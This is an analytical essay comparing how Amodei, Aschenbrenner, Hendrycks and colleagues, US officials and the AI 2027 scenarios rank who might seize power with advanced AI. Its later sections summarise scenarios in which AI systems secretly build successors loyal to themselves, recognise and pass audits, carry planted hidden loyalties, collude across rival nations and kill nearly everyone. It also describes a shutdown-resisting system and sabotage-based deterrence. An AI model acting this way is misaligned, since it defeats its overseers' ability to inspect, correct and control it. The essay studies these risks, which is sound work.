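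Amodei's choice to rank AI companies last is also open to question. A company has no army or police, but it may be able to use a state's, as the fruit companies in Davidson's example did. Amodei seems to see part of this problem, because he says the connection between AI companies and government is necessary but must have limits.

His list also leaves out the very rich, whom he discusses in a separate part of the essay about the economy. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP, which would be around $600 billion today, and Elon Musk already has roughly $700 billion. Amodei expects AI to create personal fortunes well into the trillions. He fears that a small group could then control government policy through its wealth, while ordinary citizens lose influence because the economy no longer needs their work, and he worries that this is already starting. The four tiers therefore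 rank the danger of someone taking power by force, surveillance or manipulation. A company that ranks last on that list could rank much higher if the ranking included power gained through wealth.

### Do the remedies match the order?

Amodei proposes five remedies, in roughly the same order as his list. To counter the CCP, he would ban sales of chips, chip-making tools and datacentres. He compares selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. He would oppose the sales even if powerful AI were much further away, because he thinks China will develop its own chip industry anyway and can't be made dependent on American chips. He agrees with Davidson that a ban can only delay China, by a few years at most, but he wants democracies to use that time to build AI more carefully while staying ahead.

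His second remedy is to give AI to the defence and intelligence agencies of the United States and its allies, so that they can defend countries such as Ukraine and Taiwan and weaken autocracies from the inside. The third is to limit what those governments may do at home. Amodei is most worried about four uses of AI: fully autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. He would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda by a democracy against its own citizens. He thinks existing American law may not be enough, because it would probably be constitutional for the government to record every public conversation. Nobody could have sorted through so many recordings before, but AI could use them to work out how loyal each citizen is. He would support new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment.

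Amodei finds autonomous weapons and strategic advice harder to judge, because democracies have legitimate uses for them. He asks for great caution with the weapons. Like Davidson and colleagues, he fears that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, and he suggests that branches of government other than the executive might help oversee such an army.

Amodei's fourth remedy is an international taboo on the worst abuses, some of which he would treat as crimes against humanity. The fifth is scrutiny of AI companies. He suggests companies could publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products for propaganda in their favour.

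The remedies get less binding further down the list, from an export ban to laws to promises. That fits the ranking, but promises are a weak way to restrain the companies. Amodei says ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be enough for them, then suggests they might make their promises part of it. He offers no specific remedy for non-democratic countries with datacentres beyond a footnote advising caution about building very large datacentres there.

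Other remedies conflict with each other. Denying chips to China and arming its rivals strengthens democratic governments and their AI suppliers, both of which Amodei ranks as dangers. He admits that some of the dangers are in tension. If the chip ban works, the CCP becomes less able to dominate other countries, so the ranking might change even if no one's character has changed.

### Is an autocracy a danger to other countries?

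A critic in the magazine Current Affairs objected that autocracy is an internal characteristic, which doesn't make a country aggressive. The critic calls Amodei's picture of democracies fighting autocracies "childlike" and Manichean, and warns that it leads to an arms race. The critic also says that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which each country's defensive measures look aggressive to the other, so both keep arming.

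Amodei's partial reply is that repression inside a country is a harm in itself. Even if several powers had AI of similar strength and none could conquer the others, he fears a world of autocratic blocs like the one in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Each could repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to help them resist. This supports ranking the CCP first without assuming that it would attack anyone. It is a weaker argument for arming the United States, because a stronger American army would not free anyone in China. Using intelligence services to weaken autocracies from the inside might, but a government in a security dilemma would fear exactly that.

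He says less about whether China would want to conquer other countries. Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, later offered some evidence about China's behaviour abroad. It says that the CCP uses AI to hack governments and corporations around the world, that the Chinese military uses models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that exports of Chinese surveillance technology help other autocrats stifle dissent. The exports are the best answer to the critic, since they show that repression can spread without a war. Hacking and military modernisation are common among great powers and don't show that a government wants to rule the world.

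### Should the strongest AI decide the ranking?

Another criticism of the list is that American companies and the American government are the bigger danger because they have the best systems. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, quotes Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who imagines two futures. One is communism with much higher living standards. In the other, which resembles the game *Cyberpunk 2077*, a few technology companies control most resources and only a tiny minority can use the best AI. Liu invites readers to guess which would follow if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI forever. He wants advanced AI to be open and cheap, and especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it, so he is in effect ranking the danger by who would have access.

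Amodei answers that democracies have safeguards and companies do not control a state. He undermines the first point by saying that AI could let a government get around its safeguards. The second point is stronger as long as governments can still inspect and punish companies.

He also considers two objections to the whole list. One is that nuclear weapons would deter any attempt at conquest. He replies that powerful AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, influence the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He adds that a government might take over a country through surveillance and propaganda without giving its opponents a clear moment to threaten a nuclear response.

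The other objection is that defences will improve along with attacks. Amodei thinks only comparably powerful AI could provide those defences, and that an intelligence explosion might keep widening the leader's advantage. He concludes that no authoritarian country should start this self-improvement loop first. But the argument about a growing lead applies to any leader, including a democracy or a company. It supports ranking the CCP first only if one already thinks the CCP would use the lead worse than others would.

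### Anthropic's May 2026 paper

Anthropic's May paper keeps the CCP at the top and drops the rest of the list. The company says it focuses on the CCP because that regime is "most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarianism". The paper has no category for abuse by democratic governments or AI companies. The omission may only reflect the paper's subject, competition between the United States and China.

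The paper describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its export controls and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up for the gap by adopting AI faster. Anthropic says that Chinese companies are short of computing power, and cites an analysis in which Huawei produces just 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Amodei put the CCP first partly because China might overtake the United States, which these figures make seem less likely. Anthropic says China is still close because its companies smuggle chips, use datacentres abroad, and train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation.

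In his January list, Amodei worried that host governments might seize foreign datacentres. In May, Anthropic raised a different concern, citing a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia. They can do this because American law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Countries that host datacentres are therefore dangerous partly because they could help the CCP.

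The newsletter ChinAI disputes the assumption that everything decisive will happen within about two years. It notes that in January 2025 Amodei predicted transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that Anthropic now gives 2028. A delay of one or two years doesn't refute the forecast, but a longer wait gives China more time to make its own chips and reduces what a chip ban can achieve.

### Amodei's later essays

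Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, doesn't rank anyone. He warns of a surprise seizure of power by "a range of dangerous actors" and refers readers to his January essay. By then Anthropic had been in a public dispute with the Pentagon, and his proposals for restraining the American government are more specific than in January. He wants to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the country, put such weapons under the oversight of courts and legislators, and stop the government from buying personal data in bulk from private companies. He also wants anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government to have AI at least as capable as the AI used against them.

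Amodei also gives companies more prominence than he did in January. He compares them to the East India Company, which acquired some of the powers of a state, and says that neither governments nor companies can safely be fully entrusted with AI. This narrows the gap between the two in his ranking. He would require independent testing of the most powerful models and let the government block their release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, but not the risk that a company's own leaders use AI to take power. For that risk, he mainly suggests more separation of powers within companies, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

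China remains the main foreign adversary in this essay. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to share chips and deny them to adversaries. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression, and less democratic countries could join if they met the coalition's standards. That option is new for the non-democratic countries on his January list.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) changes his position on slowing AI development. In January he had called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop or even substantially slow AI, because authoritarian countries would carry on. In September he said companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly building its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on common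 limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In January he had been sceptical of nearly all international cooperation on AI, with biological weapons as a possible exception.

The CCP still appears to be first. *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* (Chen) reports that Amodei also asked for stronger chip controls and action against distillation, and that he told CBS News his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China didn't slow down too. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to Singapore's *Straits Times*, Falcucci quotes him calling China a "grave danger" and "militarily existential". Falcucci thinks Amodei's arguments for export controls may be sound, but doubts that China will negotiate with people who describe it this way. The Chinese state-backed newspaper *Global Times* called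 the essay a "Cold War playbook".

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, but says Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he has demonstrated it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, how long it would last, and why a small advantage in models should outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. Amodei partly answers this in his June essay, where he says a country three years behind in AI might be like an army with medieval swords facing Marines from the Second World War. That comparison is about a lead of several years and doesn't show that a lead of a few months would be decisive.

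Parts of the September essay support ranking AI companies higher. Amodei says that AI systems are beginning to improve themselves across the industry, including at Anthropic. By his own account, then, American companies are entering the self-improvement loop that he didn't want an autocracy to reach first. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, named two major risks from AI, the concentration of power in one person or company and the loss of control of AI systems.

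The evaluators might help with this risk, because they would examine how companies train their models and could notice a hidden loyalty. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and thinks Amodei's warnings are a reason to stop entrusting him with so much power. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, regulation of the kind he wants would protect large companies such as Anthropic from new competitors. If so, it would leave fewer companies at the frontier, which Davidson and colleagues expect would make a coup easier. Exempting small companies would reduce this problem, and Amodei noted in January that California's and New York's AI safety laws don't apply to companies with annual revenue under $500 million.

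The article also reports that Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That much money would give Accenture a strong reason to be lenient.

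## Ranking by rival state: the China-centred national-security strategies

Amodei's list begins with the CCP, then includes democracies and his own industry, while American national-security strategists write mostly about governments, with China as the main rival. Two of their strategies are based on nearly the same view of what AI could do, but differ on whether the United States should try to develop such AI first.

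Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, published the book-length essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He makes his case about China in *The Free World Must Prevail* and argues for a government-led project in *IV. The Project*. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, noted that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis.

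In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any state's race for dominance through AI endangers every state, including the one in the lead. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

### Aschenbrenner's case for winning

Superintelligence means AI much smarter than people at nearly every mental task. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. He uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead does in war. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people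 and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. If AI improved itself quickly, a lead of months might be enough.

Like Amodei, he doesn't expect nuclear weapons to restore the balance. His reasons include tiny drones that could sabotage the weapons and robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. Strategists call a lead this large a decisive strategic advantage, meaning its holder could overpower all rivals.

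The Gulf War is a weak precedent for a contest between nuclear powers. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had already built its better equipment in quantity and trained people to use it. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly note that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany adopted it more systematically in the Second. A country whose AI could design a missile shield might still need years to build one. Aschenbrenner argues that robots would speed up production and that superhuman hacking alone might shut down an older army, but both claims are guesses about systems that nobody had built when he wrote.

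His next premise is that China could get this lead. In 2024 he thought China could already make good enough chips, at two to three times the cost of Nvidia's for the same performance, and might make them in bulk within a few years. It had also added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He expected American companies to have better algorithms, worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger, but thought their security was so poor that China could steal the algorithms. Anthropic's 2026 figures for Huawei suggest that China's chip production has grown more slowly than he feared, but this doesn't affect his argument about theft.

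Aschenbrenner is less certain about what the CCP would do with a lead. He writes that he doesn't know its intentions, so he relies on its record: the deaths under Mao, the detention of a million Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong, mass surveillance and the threat to Taiwan. His main fear is that AI would make a dictatorship permanent. Robot police and near-perfect lie detectors could find every dissenter, and obedient machines would end the risk of a coup or an uprising. He prefers democracy partly because he isn't sure which values are right and thinks a free society is better at correcting its mistakes.

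Aschenbrenner therefore concludes that the United States must win. He thinks it should tighten security at its AI companies, build its datacentres at home and use AI for defence. He also wants it to have a lead of about two years, so that it could pause for six months during the intelligence explosion to make its systems safer. With a lead of only two months, he thinks, both sides would race ahead without caution. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, put the actual lead at seven months in *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection by McGuire, Duffy and colleagues. By Aschenbrenner's standard, that leaves some margin for safety, but much less than he wants.

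Once an American victory was certain, Aschenbrenner would offer China and other adversaries a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. He thinks an earlier treaty would collapse, because a few months' lead would matter so much that each side would be tempted to cheat. But his deal requires China to trust a country that could overpower it, a position he would not accept for the United States.

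### The dangers below China

Aschenbrenner does not rank threats explicitly, and the ranking his argument implies depends on the kind of harm. For a seizure of power, the CCP comes first and the heads of AI companies probably second. In *IV. The Project*, he calls it quite plausible that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the US government once AI had replaced most of the employees who might refuse to help. He also worries that an unvetted company employee could go rogue unnoticed.

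Rogue states and terrorists rank higher if the harm is mass death. Aschenbrenner judges from history that the greatest existential risk from AI is that it will produce new means of mass killing. North Korea already has an offensive biological weapons programme, and he suspects that it is limited by its small number of top scientists, a limit that stolen AI could remove.

He also treats loss of control over AI as an extreme risk. He doesn't say whether it is worse than a Chinese victory, but he thinks a close race makes losing control more likely, so he can propose a large American lead as the remedy for every threat he names. The US government is the only actor on his list that he wants to have the strongest AI.

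### Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang: any state's bid for monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two sizes of AI lead. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its enemies in many ways, such as destroying their infrastructure by hacking, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it from conquest. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also defeat those weapons and decide its rivals' fate.

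A state might gain power over its rivals by handing AI research over to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person and is copied 10,000 times, which amounts to a million human researchers. They suppose that overall progress might become only ten times as fast, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year.

Hendrycks and colleagues think any great power might seek a lead in advanced AI. They assume that states look after their own strength because no higher authority will protect them, so the argument doesn't depend on what the CCP wants. A state that gained a monopoly would have its rivals at its mercy if it kept control of its AI, and would endanger everyone if it lost control, so rivals can't accept either result. Hendrycks and colleagues think unrestrained automated research would probably lead to loss of control, and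 that competition would make officials willing to run the risk. When Manhattan Project scientists worried that an atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, whereas leaders racing for superintelligence might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject the idea of an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They picture a desert compound that satellites could easily see. Its staff would have to include many Chinese nationals, because they make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They argue that China would not wait to take orders from the winner, or to die if the project lost control. They expect such a project typically to end in extreme escalation, and at worst in everyone's death.

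This differs from Aschenbrenner, whose writing they cite as an aggressive call to seize a strategic monopoly. But they object to an American monopoly because of how China would react and because the AI might escape control. They don't discuss how an American government with that much power would treat Americans. They also want the Western world to stay at the forefront, and warn that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where nearly all of the best AI chips come from, could give China a decisive advantage.

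### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a standoff instead of a race. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that tried for a monopoly on advanced AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might start with spying, then secretly spoil the training of a model, then openly hack a datacentre or its power supply, and as a last resort bomb the datacentre. Hendrycks and colleagues say this situation already exists and that they are not recommending attacks. They advise keeping it stable, for example by making clear which acts would provoke which response, building datacentres far from cities, and allowing inspections.

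*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the standoff would become dangerously unstable if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, because only the threat of missile strikes would be left. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that protecting a large datacentre is impractical, because building it underground could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. Aschenbrenner also expects rivals to have a strong incentive to attack each other's datacentres before one pulls ahead, and counts this among the reasons the period will be so unstable.

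Hendrycks and colleagues treat China partly as a partner. They hope it will track its AI chips as carefully as nuclear material, to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states, much as Russia secured its uranium with American help after the Soviet collapse. They say the public release of a model able to help build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than its theft by a rival superpower. Aschenbrenner wants security strong enough to stop Chinese intelligence, with researchers under constant monitoring. Hendrycks and colleagues think such measures would fail and would drive away foreign talent. They would settle for security that stops well-funded terrorists and ideological insiders.

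The table gives the place of each actor as their arguments imply it.

| Actor | Aschenbrenner | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Rival states | The CCP is the main threat to freedom | Any state that seeks a monopoly is a threat to all |
| Rogue states and terrorists | Among the worst dangers for mass death | Beyond the reach of deterrence, so they must not get the technology |
| Uncontrolled AI | Extreme risk, worse in a close race | The likely result of unrestrained automated research |
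| The US government | The right holder of the strongest AI | A danger if it seeks a monopoly |
| AI companies | Their leaders could overthrow the government | A source of leaks, and perhaps of concentrated wealth |

### Official American rankings

The official body whose position is closest to Aschenbrenner's is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the top recommendation of the 32 in the commission's November 2024 annual report was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the commission judged the two countries "neck and neck", with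 the leader varying between important technologies.

The report contains little about how China compares with other threats, because Congress created the commission to study China. The commission's choice of the Manhattan Project as a model is more revealing, because that project was once outside the control of Congress, which the commission serves. The Washington Times (2024) described it as a secret crash programme, and Aschenbrenner notes that it was kept from Congress and even from the Vice President. However, the commission's call for Congress to fund the new project implies that legislators would at least know about it.

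The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also names China as the rival. Jessica Brandt, a CFR fellow writing with McGuire and colleagues, says it calls for countering Chinese influence in international standards bodies and working with like-minded countries.

The administration's later decision to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China fits this ranking less well. McGuire thinks the sales could advance China's domestic AI computing power by two to three years in 2026 alone. Someone who ranks China first might still sell it chips in the hope of weakening China's chip industry, but Michael Horowitz, another of the fellows, said he would bet against that outcome.

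Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with long ties to the US military, organised their 2025 paper on AGI around five hard national-security problems. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes them on people losing their agency as they come to rely on AI, and on a system that resists being switched off. Neither danger is specific to one country. This list of problems helps a government prepare for many kinds of threat, but it doesn't rank actors by how much to fear them.

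### What the rivalry view takes for granted

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion about advanced AI into three doctrines. The dominance doctrine holds that the first actor to build superintelligence will gain power over everyone else. The extinction doctrine holds that people will lose control of it. The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over much of people's work without overturning the world order. Aschenbrenner is one of their main examples of the dominance doctrine. Amadori and colleagues quote Hendrycks and colleagues in support of both dominance and extinction, which is fair because the argument for deterrence depends on both.

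Ranking by rival state is most persuasive if the dominance doctrine is right. Horowitz compares AI to electricity. If AI instead spreads through the economy as electricity did, no country will suddenly be able to defeat the others. Brandt likewise thinks "race" may be the wrong word for a competition that has many events and no finish line. On this view, an autocracy could still use AI to repress its own people, but other countries would have more time to respond.

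Even if the dominance doctrine is right, a ranking of countries depends on two further assumptions. One is that a state acts as a unit. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* quotes Aschenbrenner telling an interviewer that the stakes include whether liberal democracy and the CCP survive. But some person or committee, not a political system, would have to give orders to a robot army.

The assumption is more plausible for China, where the party controls the state, than for the United States, where the president, Congress, the courts and the companies often disagree. Aschenbrenner himself drops it when he discusses company leaders. Hendrycks and colleagues keep it nearly throughout, which leaves a gap in their strategy of threatening to sabotage projects that could give one state power over others. Davidson's account of executive coups suggests that a president could build obedient robots to use against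 his own citizens with much less advanced AI. China would have little reason to sabotage that project, so deterrence between states could work without preventing a coup.

These strategies also assume that domestic checks will hold after a victory. Amadori and colleagues doubt this, especially for democracies. They describe "snap coups", in which whoever controls superintelligence, legitimately or through a backdoor, uses it to overturn every other authority in the country. Davidson and colleagues expect that centralising AI development in a single national project would make a coup easier.

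### Would American checks hold?

Aschenbrenner anticipates the objection that government control of advanced AI could lead to tyranny. He calls his reply Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century thinker who distrusted new schemes and valued institutions that had lasted. He argues that the US military could already seize power, but that laws, courts and shared norms, including generals' readiness to refuse illegal orders, have prevented it for centuries. He adds that nobody proposes to guard against nuclear tyranny by giving private companies their own bombs, and says the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

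This reply relies on generals, but the obedient robots he expects to protect a dictator could also replace the Americans who might refuse an illegal order, however old the country's institutions are.

He does offer some new safeguards. Congress would be involved, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the project's main officials. The project could be a joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and the government rather than a nationalised laboratory, with the Pentagon dealing with the companies much as it deals with Boeing. Allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would join, which he thinks would provide further checks on how the United States used its power.

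His model for the alliance is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt promised that neither country would use nuclear weapons without the other's consent. That precedent is discouraging, because American law cut off most nuclear cooperation in 1946 and Britain gave up its veto in 1948. Senate confirmation would probably do more, but it controls who gets a job rather than what they do once AI has replaced most of their staff.

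Aschenbrenner's stronger argument is that the government would be a better choice than a company's chief executive with the same power and no elections, courts or Congress above him, if those were the only options. He thinks a government project is inevitable once officials understand what superintelligence is, so the useful work is to design it well and start early. He acknowledges that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks on such a project or its chain of command should function.

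*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) draws on interviews with over 100 specialists, including special forces operators, AI researchers and constitutional lawyers. It treats the concentration of power as a real drawback of a national project and favours a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons. That chain ends with the president, so it is good at preventing unauthorised use but offers much less protection against misuse by the president.

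Hendrycks and colleagues avoid part of the problem by opposing a single project. They would leave AI development with companies, under light rules such as mandatory testing and clearer liability. They also propose checks that Aschenbrenner doesn't mention. One is to give every citizen a key to a share of computing power, which only that citizen could switch on or lease. Workers can withhold their labour now, and the keys would let people withhold computing power after AI had taken their jobs. Cash payments wouldn't give people the same leverage, because a later government could stop them. The keys would address the worry that rulers will no longer need their citizens, as long as the government can't take over the datacentres.

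Their other check is to require AI systems to be loyal to the people they work for, but also to take reasonable care not to harm the public and never to lie. Loyalty alone would give a would-be dictator what he needs, but the duty to the public might make a military robot refuse him. Hendrycks and colleagues don't explain how that duty would apply to a soldier's work, where harming people is often lawful.

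### Could the companies seize power instead?

In 2026 the argument that companies could seize power appeared in mainstream foreign policy. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for CFR, writes that if the leading AI companies achieved superintelligence, they could launch cyberattacks, wield political influence or invent exotic weapons "to seize power". He adds that superintelligence may not arrive, and he doesn't describe how a company would seize power. The passage is important because a scholar who studies competition between states regards companies as powers in their own right.

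His evidence is mostly about money and knowledge. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. These figures exclude military spending, which is unlikely to close a gap of more than thirty to one. The companies also understand their models better than regulators do, and could cut weaker countries off from AI in a dispute over tax or regulation. These advantages don't give the companies armies, but they do mean that a government might learn about a dangerous new capability only after a company already had it.

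Segal thinks the United States has no settled balance of power between companies and the state. His example is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk while the company's model was supporting American military operations in Iran. The government could punish a company it depended on, which suggests that the state still had more power. The dispute also suggests that the checks Aschenbrenner relies on include companies that can refuse the government, and a merged national project would remove those.

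Segal says there is little question that the party is in command in China, and he counts its stable relationship with companies as a competitive advantage. Someone worried about a dictator with obedient AI would see that relationship as dangerous, because no company there could refuse him.

Segal advises American officials to build strong relations with the companies, keep regulation friendly to innovation and avoid politicising the relationship. These steps would help the United States stay ahead of China but would do little to stop a company from seizing power, which implies that he ranks falling behind China as the more pressing danger.

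## Rankings implied by scenarios: AI 2027 and others

Segal warns that AI companies could seize power but doesn't describe how. Scenario writers must describe how, because their stories have to end with somebody in charge, so they imply a ranking of actors without stating one. Readers can infer the ranking from who gains the lead in AI, who tries to take control, which check on power fails, and who holds power at the end.

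The answers can point to different actors. A company may build the best AI and lose control of it, and people who never plotted to take power may end up in charge. The most informative answer is often which check failed, because a writer who has Congress fail in every version of a story probably doesn't expect much of Congress.

### The two endings of AI 2027

The best-known example is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), a month-by-month account of how superintelligence might arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and his four co-authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote one ending in which the United States keeps racing China and another in which it slows down.

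In AI 2027, an American company leads the race to build advanced AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real company, and put its competitors three to nine months behind. China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027 but can't catch up, mainly because it has too little computing power. By August, China has 10% of the world's AI computing power, compared with 20% for OpenBrain and 70% for all American companies combined.

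In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human and has goals its makers never intended. The safety team finds signs of this, and a whistleblower leaks its memo to the *New York Times*. The White House then sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive, but drops the idea after OpenBrain's employees protest. The two endings split when the committee decides whether to keep using Agent-4.

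In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4, and Agent-5 gives the committee members the evidence that makes them trust it. China's leader, frightened by his researchers' warnings, offers large concessions for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he would stop when he is winning, and he carries on. The American and Chinese AI systems then make a secret bargain behind a public peace deal, and the joint successor they design kills nearly everyone in 2030.

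In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds models whose reasoning people can read. To protect the shrinking American lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. He closes the AI projects of the five companies closest behind OpenBrain and moves most of their computing power to OpenBrain, giving it half the world's supply. The committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. China's misaligned AI betrays the CCP in a secret deal with the American AI. Around 2030, a bloodless coup in China leads to elections, and other countries join a world government under obvious American control.

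In *AI 2027*, AI systems hold power at the end of the race scenario, and a committee of American insiders seems to hold it at the end of the slowdown scenario. The CCP holds power in neither. China matters mostly as the reason Americans give for not slowing down, since its leading company is always a few months behind. Aschenbrenner fears that China might win the race, whereas in *AI 2027* fear of China causes much of the harm, and China's leaders ask for a pause.

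According to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues based the race ending on what seemed most plausible to them, then looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point. So they rank AI itself above any human actor, and they rank the committee first only if people keep control.

Congress and the courts do badly in both endings. In a note, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed to stop OpenBrain. By early 2027, basically only the executive branch can. Congress issues subpoenas after the leak, but the White House decides what happens next.

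### The struggle inside the committee

The slowdown ending comes with a long supplement on power grabs. Some committee members fantasise about taking over the world, and their two main routes are hidden loyalties and formal authority over the AI. Davidson and colleagues also describe both.

If the Spec, the document that sets out how OpenBrain's models should behave, tells them to obey the chief executive, he could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this would probably not be illegal, so training the models to obey the law might not prevent it.

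The passage gives the executive and the president nearly the same excuse. The executive tells himself that he must act before the president orders that the AI be loyal to him personally. The president tells himself that nobody elected the executive and that he himself is only restoring democratic authority. Each man's fear of the other gives him a reason to move first, and nothing in the passage suggests which is more dangerous.

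The worry that the head of an AI company could use AGI to take power predates AI 2027, which cites an old email from Ilya Sutskever to Elon Musk and Sam Altman that became public through the lawsuit between Musk and Altman. Sutskever shared the concern that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and argued that OpenAI shouldn't adopt a structure that would allow one either.

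Nobody in the story acts on the temptation to take power in 2027. Some who could aren't ruthless enough, while others fear that their allies or the AI would betray them. The AI's readable reasoning also makes a secret loyalty much harder to hide, and every committee member can inspect the logs of everyone's conversations with the models. As the 2028 election approaches, the committee gives both parties the same access to AI, partly out of principle and partly because a member might otherwise alert the public.

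Kokotajlo and colleagues doubt that this can last, because people will eventually notice how much power the committee has and demand it back. The committee will then have to give it up or use AI to end democracy. If its members disagree, the AI systems won't serve only one side, and Congress could gain real influence. If the ambitious members purge or buy off the rest, they could probably keep power indefinitely. Some might want to because a more open system would expose their past crimes. Kokotajlo and colleagues call both outcomes plausible and don't choose between them. The danger they describe comes less from a particular office than from agreement among ten to twenty insiders.

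### Three shorter stories

No single person takes over in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, but one does in its later story, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, which has the same company and dates. In July 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. He has private access to a version of Agent-3 that refuses nothing and keeps no logs, and he asks it whether he could make the company's models secretly loyal to him.

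On the pretext of investigating insider threats, he persuades a few submissive employees to give him the access he lacks. Once some of the monitoring is off, his copies of Agent-3 retrain OpenBrain's systems on corrupted data. By the time the Oversight Committee arrives and takes away his special access, Agent-4 is already working for him.

The government then unknowingly helps him by merging rival projects into OpenBrain to stay ahead of China. The rival executives suspect him and demand an audit, but Agent-5 recognises the tests and passes them. It also plants weaknesses in the Pentagon's autonomous weapons and raises his standing on social media. A politician with close ties to him wins the 2028 election. He ends up holding the real power while the president is a figurehead, much like a Japanese shogun and emperor.

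The story assumes that developers can give AI the goals they intend, that nobody can reliably check what those goals are, that one company has a commanding lead, and that its chief executive wants power. The AI Futures Project admits that the first two assumptions are hard to reconcile, because developers can't easily be sure they have instilled goals that nobody can inspect. It also notes that a chief executive with a loyal AI would look the same from outside as one whose AI was using him and planned to turn on him later.

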